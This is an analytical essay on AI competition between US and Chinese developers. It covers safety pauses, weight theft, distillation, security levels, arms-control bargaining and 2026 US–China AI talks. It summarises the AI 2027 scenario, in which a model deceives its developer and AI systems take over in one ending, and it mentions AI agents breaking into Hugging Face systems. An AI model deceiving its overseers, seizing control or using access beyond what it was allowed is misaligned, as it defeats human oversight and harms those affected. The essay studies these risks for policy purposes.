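Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was more sceptical from the start. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to his company's own delay. Meta wasn't one of the two leading companies, so its delay is another case of restraint without a lead. But a company can keep developing a model while postponing its launch, so this kind of delay sets it back less than stopping training would.

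The US government opposed slowing down. Trump answered Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Parrack disputes that slowing down would let China pull ahead, arguing that pacing may slow overall US progress little, if at all. Lifland wants the country to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that it is serious about reaching an agreement. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* falls somewhere in between, proposing, among other things, that the United States extend its lead to gain time to manage the risks.

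These disagreements matter for the companies too. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in early September that no lab had made enough progress on alignment and monitoring to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI had restarted its largest run just over a week earlier. He and many others at the leading companies want someone to impose restraint on all of them, and the US government is the obvious candidate.

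### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company. Amodei sees it as supporting steps similar to the embedded evaluators he had proposed.

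The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, and no Chinese developer signed it. It lets each company choose its own pace, and voluntary restraint of this kind doesn't last in Gan's model. An auditor might confirm that a company had followed its own controls, but couldn't make any company wait for the others.

At the time of the ceremony, OpenAI was nine days into its September pause and had stopped RL training on its frontier models. The accord did not oblige any other signatory to slow down while OpenAI made its repairs.

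### What a real test would need

A better test would compare companies that had leads of different lengths but faced similar warnings. The summer of 2026 came fairly close, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had incidents within a few weeks. But the two companies were too evenly matched for the difference in their responses to show much about the effect of a lead. OpenAI's incident was also more serious.

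Researchers would also need to know what each company believed about its rivals, including their unreleased models, before it decided whether to pause. A later account isn't good enough, because a company that paused may want to describe the decision as a sacrifice, while one that continued may want to say its competitors left it no choice.

Decisions to carry on matter as much as decisions to pause, but they are much harder to find. A company may announce a pause to show that it is responsible, but it has little reason to announce that it considered one and decided against it. Counting only known pauses will therefore exaggerate how often developers hold back. Embedded evaluators could help correct this if companies let them read internal discussions of proposed delays and publish how many the company rejected.

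To test whether restraint depends on a lead, the pause would have to last long enough to threaten the company's position, probably months, while a rival kept working and visibly caught up. Staying paused until the safety work was finished would count heavily against the idea, while resuming before then would support it.

Anthropic's pretraining delay may soon provide a modest test. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. If OpenAI released a much stronger model before then and Anthropic still extended the delay, that would be better evidence of restraint without a lead than anything that happened in 2026. If Anthropic instead started pretraining in January, its safeguards might be ready, or it might have decided that it couldn't wait any longer. Outsiders could tell which only if Anthropic had published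 its criteria in advance and let someone else check them.

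## Model theft and distillation: security protects a lead and costs part of it

Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run in November 2026 partly to improve the security of its model weights. A single theft can give a rival the results of months of work. But strong security slows research, so a developer that adopts it loses some of the lead it is trying to protect.

Cutting computers off from the internet slows researchers by making outside software harder to use. Vetting slows hiring and excludes some people. Restricting access to the weights means fewer researchers can experiment with the newest model. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops, and expects companies to confine the weights to data centres. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres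 rely on Chinese-made components that an adversary could compromise. A developer that waited for safer components would lose more time.

### How a short lead can make theft more likely

A developer whose lead shrinks has fewer months to spare for security. If it postpones security measures, theft becomes more likely. A theft then shortens the lead again, leaving even less time for security.

Suppose strong security delays research by two months and cuts the chance of a theft from 40% to 10%, and that a theft eliminates the lead. A developer with a 12-month lead can expect to keep 0.9 × 10 = 9 months of it with strong security and 0.6 × 12 = 7.2 months without. A developer with a three-month lead can expect to keep 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 months with strong security and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 months without. If the second developer cares only about its lead, it will forgo strong security and accept the 40% risk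 of theft.

More generally, if security costs c months and lowers the chance of theft from p to q, it increases the expected lead only when the initial lead is longer than

c(1 − q) / (p − q),

which is six months in this example. The numbers are invented, and the threshold depends heavily on them. If the developer could do half the security work without delaying research, the cost would fall to one month and the threshold to three.

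### The theft in *AI 2027*

The best-known account of a theft that ends a lead is a fictional one, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project. It is based on forecasts, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The theft takes place in February 2027, and the team considers its forecasts for the years up to 2026 much better grounded than the later ones.

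In the story, an American company called OpenBrain is about six months ahead of DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, in mid-2026 (ChinaTalk's estimate of the real gap is similar). China has only about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its weaker models are less help with research, so its leaders decide to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security, so they must choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that may be too well protected to steal.

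In the scenario AI 2027, China waits to steal Agent-2, a model that can triple the speed of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress. The US government adds security requirements to its contract with OpenBrain after seeing what Agent-2 can do, but China steals the weights before the new requirements can help.

OpenBrain's lead just after the theft was presumably close to zero, apart from the time DeepCent needed to get the model running efficiently, though the story gives no figure. By August OpenBrain is two months ahead again. DeepCent has half as much computing power as OpenBrain and advances at about half the speed, even though a spy has given it the design of OpenBrain's next model.

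OpenBrain's lead has shrunk from six months to two, but the gap in algorithms has grown. In early 2026 AI made OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast, so a six-month lead equaled about nine months of progress at the ordinary human rate. The multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027 and 25 in August, so a two-month lead equals 20 to 50 months of progress at that rate. China's leaders therefore fear a critical military disadvantage. But a pause would use up the lead in calendar time, which is only two months.

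### A decision with two months left

In September the safety team finds signs that OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company. The team wants to go back to an older model. The managers are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is close behind. After the findings leak to the press, a committee of company managers and government officials has to decide. Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would sacrifice the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute.

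*AI 2027* has two endings from this point. In one, OpenBrain races on, its AI systems eventually take over, and humanity does not survive. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its own fears. OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, proves that Agent-4 has been lying, and shuts it down. It builds a replacement whose reasoning people can read, but this model speeds up AI research only 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4.

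By December the two sides have equally capable models. OpenBrain doesn't have a trustworthy model as good as October's Agent-4 until January, so the slowdown sets it back about three months, a month more than its lead. With the six-month lead it had before the theft, it could probably have made the same change and stayed ahead.

OpenBrain recovers by getting more computing power. The president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of the five largest trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By February 2028, OpenBrain's best model speeds up research 200-fold and DeepCent's 150-fold. American cyberattacks, and China's precautions against them, are also slowing DeepCent by 40%.

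This recovery depends on a good deal of cooperation. The heads of the five companies accept token payments and give up their independence in exchange for a role in the merged project. The ending is meant as a hopeful path from the same starting point, not as a recommended plan. It shows how a theft could limit a safety decision seven or eight months later, but not how likely that is.

Security also hinders alignment work in the story. When the government requires security clearances, OpenBrain sidelines or fires some employees who sympathise with AI safety because it fears leaks. By October, only about ten people with access to the secret project have at least a year's experience of aligning highly advanced AI. The slowdown works partly because OpenBrain reverses this policy and lets outsiders in.

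### What each kind of copying transfers

A thief who copies the weights gets the whole model at once, even if the developer has not released it. The lead falls to roughly the age of the stolen model. If China had stolen a model that OpenBrain had finished four months earlier, OpenBrain would have kept a lead of about four months. The thief still needs computing power to run the model and does not automatically learn how to build the next one, which is why OpenBrain can pull ahead again after losing Agent-2.

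Distillation transfers only part of a model's capability, and the follower has to train its own model. Distillation also requires access to the original model's outputs, so it normally works only on released models. A developer that withholds a model to protect its lead gives up the revenue from selling that model.

Leaked research ideas can help a rival develop every later model faster, so a steady leak could keep a lead short for years even if nobody stole any weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, points out that ideas are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and that some can pass to a rival in a short conversation. Weights are easier to protect because a company can keep them in a few well-guarded places.

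| What the rival copies | What it gains | Likely effect on the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The complete model, almost immediately | Falls to about the age of the stolen model, then may grow again |
| Outputs (distillation) | Part of a released model's capability, after more training | Shrinks, but the lead from unreleased models mostly remains |
| Research ideas | Faster or cheaper development of its own models | Shrinks gradually, and stays short if the leaks continue |

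Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, shows why leaks of ideas are hard to stop. He expected about 2,000 employees of the leading American company to have access to important insights through 2026. He starts by assuming that 0.5% of these employees work for the other side, roughly in line with the Manhattan Project, and has the rate peak at 1%, or 20 people, in 2026. Limiting access to 100 employees would reduce the expected number to one but shut out 1,900 others. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain can do this in 2027 without losing much time because AI systems do most of its research. The same restriction a year earlier would presumably have slowed it far more.

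### Distillation in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude by training their own models on its outputs without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. The three companies mainly targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools, which Anthropic considers Claude's most distinctive strengths.

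Some distillation is legitimate. Fortune's (2026) coverage of the accusation raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method that developers routinely apply to their own models to make cheaper versions. It complains that the three companies broke its terms of service and got around its ban on commercial access from China.

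Anthropic is confident that it identified the right companies, and says that others in the industry saw some of the same activity. But most of the evidence comes from its own records, which outsiders can't easily check, and the company uses the episode to argue for chip export controls, which it already supported.

The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much the rivals gained. A small set of well-chosen questions might help a developer more than millions of ordinary ones, so DeepSeek did not necessarily benefit least. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July, but the February findings can't show how much Claude contributed to that ranking.

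Anthropic claims only that these developers' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. ChinaTalk's estimates suggest that distillation closes at most about seven months of the gap. The figure is probably lower, because those seven months also include the benefit of reusing American techniques.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax was still collecting Claude's outputs when Anthropic released a new model, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. If this is typical, a developer that releases a better model has only a short head start before others begin learning from it, though they still need time to train on what they collect.

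In response, Anthropic built systems to detect suspicious patterns of use and groups of coordinated accounts. It also tightened identity checks on the types of account most often abused, and began sharing warning signs with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. It is working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for training without making them worse for customers. These defences probably slow research less than strict protection of the weights does, because they affect customers more than the company's own researchers. Anthropic also warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so the leader may lose part of its lead to a model with fewer protections.

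### Security levels and what Anthropic recommends

The usual scale for protecting weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers with no particular target | Up to $10,000 |
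| SL3 | Major criminal groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | State-backed groups in a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The most capable states, treating the target as a top priority | Up to $1 billion |

In December 2024, Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at SL2 and thought Google might be at SL3. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most companies at SL2 or SL3. OpenBrain's story goes wrong while the company is at SL3, because that level would not stop a determined government.

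Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets out how much protection it thinks every frontier developer should have at each of four capability thresholds, and what it plans to do itself:

| Threshold | Recommended for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| AI can help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapon | Precautions against opportunistic theft | Keep or improve its existing protections |
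| AI can replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Roughly SL4 | Extend protections of at least the same strength to more uses |
| AI with wide access to sensitive systems could carry out sabotage | Internal restrictions, code review and monitoring, with no stated level for the weights | Report on its models and monitoring |
| AI can automate or dramatically speed up AI research | Roughly SL4, strong enough that even groups backed by leading states gain little from theft | Log and check critical development work, and research much stronger security |

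Anthropic said in November that it had met the last of these thresholds, but it does not promise to reach SL4 unilaterally. It commits instead to ambitious security projects, and its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* records that it had started two by April 2026. The strongest protection therefore depends on what competitors do. Anthropic's pause commitment separates recommendations from promises in the same way.

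The policy also links security to cooperation. Developers that accept a credible industry-wide safety regime would not need to guard their weights against each other, so an agreement could reduce both the delay that security causes and the pressure to race.

A commenter on *The Checklist* considers SL4 too low and argues that developers need at least SL5 once AI speeds up all AI research more than fivefold. This is partly compatible with Anthropic's position, because Anthropic's threshold is only a doubling of the pace of progress. But SL5 may take so long to build that a company would have to start well before the speedup reached fivefold. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* suggests that SL5 could take five years of research and massive investment. Dean forecasts that getting from SL3 to SL5 would take about 12 months if the government made it a top priority and AI systems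 with superhuman hacking skills helped.

Even on Dean's estimate, a company that waited until its lead was in danger would probably be too late. Starting early costs money but need not use up much of the lead, since most of the work can be done alongside research. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first set of requirements for the level, calls for standards that interfere with productivity as little as possible. If the standards achieve this, developers with shorter leads will be able to spare the time for strong security.

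### Whether a tight race could improve security

A company in a close race might plausibly protect its weights better, because losing them could lose it the race. A more valuable lead does justify spending more money on security, but it doesn't justify giving up more of the lead. In the earlier example, if every month of lead becomes twice as valuable, the loss from a theft doubles, but so does the loss from the delay that security causes, so the threshold remains six months and the decision doesn't change.

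The objection is stronger if a thief could overtake the leader by combining the stolen model with its own research. If a theft left the developer two months behind, strong security would be worthwhile with any lead above four months, instead of six. Rivals may also try harder to steal the model in a close race. If the chance of theft without strong security rose from 40% to 70%, while the chance with it stayed at 10%, the threshold would fall from six months to three.

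Dean expected companies to invest little in security in 2025 because DeepSeek's open-weight models were close to the American frontier, so companies gained more from letting their staff use the weights freely than from securing them. He expected companies to move towards SL3 in 2026, even though the lead over China would stay at about six months, because that lead would matter more once AI began to speed up research. In his account, a developer protects its models when others don't already have something nearly as good. Developers with almost equal models have less reason to steal from each other or to invest in security.

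Anthropic's November delay is some evidence for the objection, because its rivals were close and security was one of its reasons for delaying. But Anthropic might not have delayed as long for security alone.

A theft might itself lead to better security. In *AI 2027*, the White House sends military and intelligence staff to protect OpenBrain, but only after China has stolen Agent-2. From then on, China has to train its own models. The loop stops because the government, which had left security mostly to the company, takes over some of the work.

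A company also has less reason to prevent theft than its country does. An American developer's closest rival is usually another American company, while the thief it has most reason to fear is a foreign government. If China stole one company's best model, every American developer would lose some of its lead over China. But only the company that slows down to prevent the theft falls behind its American rivals. A company with only a month's lead at home may therefore put off two months of security work, even if China is much further behind. A law requiring the same work of every American developer would remove this reason to wait.

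## Bargaining from ahead and from parity: nuclear arms control and US-China AI talks

An American law could make every American developer wait, but binding Chinese developers would take an agreement between governments. Anthropic claims that China is most likely to engage on safety when the United States has a large lead. Theory and history only partly support this claim. A lead improves the terms the leader can expect, but it can also give the follower a reason to wait until it can get better terms.

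### What a lead changes in a bargain

The standard model comes from the political scientist James Fearon (1995), who asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why states fight when a war leaves both sides worse off than a settlement would. The model fits a technological race with few changes. Two countries compete for a prize worth 1. The leader would win with probability p, and racing would cost the leader a and the follower b. If they race, the leader can expect p − a and the follower 1 − p − b. Any agreement that gives the leader a share between

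p − a and p + b

is therefore better for both than racing.

If a and b are both 0.1 and the leader has an 80% chance of winning, the two sides can agree on any share for the leader between 0.7 and 0.9. If the chance is 50%, the range is 0.4 to 0.6. The lead shifts the range in the leader's favour but doesn't change its width, which is a + b, or 0.2. In an AI agreement, a larger share might mean a bigger allowance of computing power or lighter inspections.

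The danger of a race is one of its costs. Suppose that racing has no other cost, but that it has a probability r of causing a catastrophe that destroys the prize. If both sides agree on r, the range is exactly r wide, however large the lead. If they disagree, its width is the average of their two estimates, with the leader's estimate weighted by p and the follower's by 1 − p:

| Leader's chance of winning | Both put the risk at 20% | Only the leader does; the follower says 0% | Only the follower does; the leader says 0% |
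|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The further ahead the leader is, the more the room for agreement depends on how much it fears a catastrophe, so a leader that is far ahead and unafraid has little to bargain about.

### Why the follower may wait

Fearon also described a commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side can't trust the other to honour it after the balance of power changes. Suppose a and b are again 0.1, and the leader's chance is 80% today but both sides expect it to fall to 50% within two years. The follower can get at most 0.3 from a deal today, but could expect about 0.5 at parity. If it waits, the leader might race in the meantime, which would leave the follower with an expected 0.1. Waiting is still the better choice unless the follower thinks the leader is more likely than not to race.

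The leader has the opposite worry, that the follower will sign an agreement and then demand new terms at parity. Racing now is worth 0.7 to the leader, but it can expect only about 0.5 if the agreement is renegotiated at parity. The follower could compensate it by conceding the whole prize until the balance shifts, but that would be enough only if at least 40% of the prize's value arrived during those two years. Otherwise the leader does better by racing now, even though a lasting agreement would be better for both.

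In this model, the size of the lead matters less than whether both sides expect it to last. A steady six-month lead could be a better basis for an agreement than a two-year lead that both expect to disappear.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear production, starting with the uranium mines. Countries that broke the rules would face punishments that no Security Council member could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the controls were working.

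The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded five days later by proposing the opposite sequence, in which countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy those they had, then work out the controls. In December the commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, and the UN never adopted it. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949.

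The commitment problem fits this outcome well. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have given up its bomb project in return for an American promise to disarm later, but it could have its own bomb within a few years if it waited. The United States had a reason to act while it was still ahead, and Marc Trachtenberg (1988), in *A "Wasting Asset"*, found that some American officials took the idea of preventive war seriously around 1950. The government never adopted it.

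Historians give other explanations for the plan's failure. David Holloway (1994), in *Stalin and the Bomb*, argues that Stalin was determined to have a Soviet bomb, and had ordered an all-out effort to build it in August 1945. If so, the plan would probably have failed whatever its terms. Larry Gerber (1982), in *The Baruch Plan and the Origins of the Cold War*, is more critical of the American side. Baruch had added the rule about vetoes to an earlier American report, and the Soviet Union depended on its veto because it expected to lose most votes at the UN. Inspectors would also have opened a secretive country to foreigners. The United States also tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, while the delegates were negotiating.

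The monopoly allowed the United States to insist on disarming last, and it made failure easier for Americans to accept. It doesn't explain other causes, such as Soviet secrecy and the distrust between two governments whose wartime alliance was breaking down.

### The agreements of 1972

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing the number of missiles and bombers on each side. The Soviet Union, which was far behind, refused. It then built missiles quickly. Talks on limiting them began in November 1969, when the two countries had roughly equal numbers of land-based missiles. In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed a treaty on missile defences and a five-year agreement on offensive missiles.

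Parity was only approximate, and it hid large leads in particular weapons:

| Weapon | Who was ahead | What the 1972 agreements did |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based long-range missiles | The Soviet Union, in numbers | Froze launchers at 1,054 American and about 1,600 Soviet |
| Submarine-launched missiles | The United States, but Soviet numbers were rising fast | Capped launchers at 710 American and 950 Soviet |
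| Missile defences | The United States, in technology | Allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors each |
| Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | The United States | No limit |
| Long-range bombers | The United States | No limit |

Missiles with multiple warheads are the clearest case of a lead hindering an agreement. The United States, which had already tested them, proposed to ban further tests and deployment, with inspections on Soviet soil. This would have preserved its lead. The Soviet Union proposed to ban production but allow tests, which would have let it catch up. Neither accepted the other's terms. The Soviet Union tested its own version in 1973 and began deploying it soon afterwards, so the United States lost its lead and got nothing in return.

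Missile defence supports the opposite view. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected limits on defences. The Nixon administration then funded a more advanced American system, partly as something to trade away, and the Soviet Union came to favour limits. Many supporters of the programme concluded that a lead makes a rival willing to negotiate. The American lead could have that effect because the United States was willing to give it up.

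In *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), John Maurer argues that the Nixon administration wanted to cap missile numbers, where the Soviet Union was building faster, while staying free to compete on technology. On this reading, the agreements were a trade between countries with different leads, made possible by an overall balance.

Much else had changed since 1946. Each country could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. Both could retaliate after any attack, which made an expensive race for defences look pointless. The Vietnam War had made Congress reluctant to pay for new weapons. The Soviet Union had fought China on their shared border in 1969, and Nixon's visit to Beijing in February 1972 gave Moscow another reason to improve relations with Washington.

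A third case is also evidence that agreement doesn't require parity. In 1963 the United States had several times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, yet the two agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The treaty did little to change the nuclear balance, so neither side had much reason to hold out for better terms. A lead seems to be an obstacle mainly when an agreement would preserve or remove it.

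### An enforced tie

AI 2040's Plan A would remove the American lead. In the scenario, a series of alarming incidents in the late 2020s convinces an American president that AI is getting out of control, and the president proposes joint regulation to China. According to Astral Codex Ten, China accepts because it shares many of the American fears and because it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve its position.

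Under the agreement, which doesn't rely on trust, the two countries first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. This is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. The countries then trace existing chips by checking customer records and looking for large data centres, which are hard to hide. Finally, they move the chips to licensed sites that each side can audit. Companies keep training models at these sites, under a capability limit that both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to develop. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising the 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, put the cost of the initial hardware at less than $10 billion, plus an extra 0.1% to 1% on the cost of each new data centre.

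Letting others catch up is one of the plan's aims as well as a concession to China. Kokotajlo thinks it would be terrible for a few chief executives, or one president, to control all the most capable AI systems. He expects the gap to close by itself once the leaders slow down and publish their research. The follower also no longer has a reason to wait, because it gets parity at once.

The leader is harder to persuade to accept an enforced tie, especially when its lead is large. In the version of the bargaining model where a race can destroy the prize, a leader with an 80% chance of winning accepts an equal split only if it puts the risk of catastrophe at 37.5% or more. For a leader with a 60% chance, the threshold is about 17%. Kokotajlo would accept a tie in either case, since he thinks AI systems are more likely than not to turn on people under current conditions. The model is too strict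 in treating the prize as fixed, because safer AI could be worth more to both countries.

The commitment problem remains. If the agreement collapsed after several years, the race would resume with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power, and the United States would no longer be ahead. The plan calls for destroying the data centres built since the agreement, so that both sides return roughly to where they started. But that would restore only the old balance of computing power, because Chinese developers would keep everything they had learned from American research.

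Plan A avoids some of the Baruch Plan's difficulties. Each country regulates its own companies, so no international authority has to own anything, and both countries accept inspection at the same time. But China would still have to let foreign auditors into its most sensitive sites. The plan's creators estimate a 5% to 20% chance that it, or something like it, will happen.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, propose a stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit that some openly available models exceeded in 2025. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. They list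 the loss of the American lead among the proposal's drawbacks, and estimate that if only the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint halt by the United States and China would also depend on their lead over the rest of the world, because if they didn't make other countries comply, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

### Sabotage as an answer to a large lead

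If the follower expects to fall further behind instead of catching up, it has a reason to act early. Suppose the leader has a 60% chance of winning a conflict today and will have a 95% chance once AI takes over its research. If winning is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, attacking the leader's project now is worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to the follower. Bargaining later would give it at most 0.15, because the leader could get 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85 by fighting.

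*Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) builds on this incentive. It argues that a country bidding for AI dominance should expect sabotage from its rivals, who would otherwise face either a dominant enemy or an AI system that nobody controls. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if these failed, bomb data centres. The paper calls the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If this is right, a very large lead would give the leader less time than it appears to, because rivals might sabotage its work. The threat might also slow a race between countries that refused to slow down voluntarily.

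This kind of deterrence requires the follower to know when the leader is about to pull away, but AI progress has no moment as obvious as a nuclear test. An attack might also cause only a short delay if the leader had copies of its weights elsewhere, and it could start a war between nuclear powers. SL5 security would protect the weights from theft, but it would also make the leader's work harder for a rival to monitor or quietly disrupt, so a frightened rival might resort to bombing sooner.

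Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reach a different conclusion from similar premises in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). A government races to superintelligence because it expects a decisive military advantage, but they argue that the same expectation makes racing dangerous. If superintelligence is that powerful, rivals have reason to start a war to prevent it, a hurried developer may lose control of it, and whoever does control it could threaten democracy at home. They conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint if each could verify that the other was holding back, as in Carlsmith's stag hunt.

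In the bargaining model, their argument widens the range of acceptable agreements but does not establish who should get the larger share. It also requires governments to believe in both the military prize and the danger, because a government that believes only in the prize will not see a trap.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The strongest argument for bargaining from ahead is that a follower with no hope of catching up has nothing to gain by waiting. Aschenbrenner's plan relies on this when it offers China a share of the benefits once an American victory is certain. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the United States is ahead now but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

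The Baruch Plan shows how large a lead might have to be, since even a monopoly on the bomb did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop trying to build its own. A follower with no hope of catching up also faces a commitment problem, because nothing forces the leader to hand over the promised share once it has won.

The talks that began in 2026 are a weak test of either view, because neither country has given up much. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators interpreted the American request for talks as a sign that the United States feared China was gaining the upper hand. American officials describe their country as the leader. Each side could therefore believe it was negotiating from strength.

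Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead the AI dialogue as part of their trade negotiations. They held the first session during the talks of 20–23 September and scheduled the next for no later than the end of November, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China did too. Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

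The channel could be useful without limiting anyone's progress. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely reason to use it would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

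Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), says that Xi called for more coordination on AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Xi and President Joe Biden had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

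These steps require little sacrifice, so they resemble the 1963 test ban more than the 1972 agreements. Countries can share warnings and promise to keep humans involved no matter who is ahead. A limit on training or computing power would affect the lead itself, and neither government has announced one.

The United States also shows little sign of wanting to trade away its lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, it restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports. Chips are probably its most valuable bargaining asset, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent presenting the technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely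 good", though he added that it needed watching. A president who believes this has little reason to make concessions for a safety agreement, and would have even less reason if the United States were further ahead.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. An American slowdown would slow Chinese developers too. Like the pause Lifland wants, it would also show China that the American government was serious, which an offer made while racing at full speed could not do. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but the unfinished business AsiaOne lists for that meeting concerns tariffs, not limits on AI.

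## The gap between American and Chinese models in 2026, and why its measures disagree

How much the United States would give up by joining an agreement or slowing down alone depends on how far ahead it is. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would make them comfortable with slowing down, and none had a clear answer.

The size of the existing lead is also in dispute. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). The next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. A day after Chow's article, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies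 reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the same model was far behind at hacking. The most capable models were able to run arbitrary code on the target in 20 of 41 tasks on average, while Kimi K3 was unable to do so in any.

### The measures side by side

Some of the year's figures compare test scores directly. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, uses LiveBench, a test of questions, puzzles and tasks. In October it put the best Chinese model 3% behind, according to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the gap at 2.7% in April, Caixin Global (2026) reports. Artificial Analysis uses a weighted average of ten tests of economically useful work, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*.

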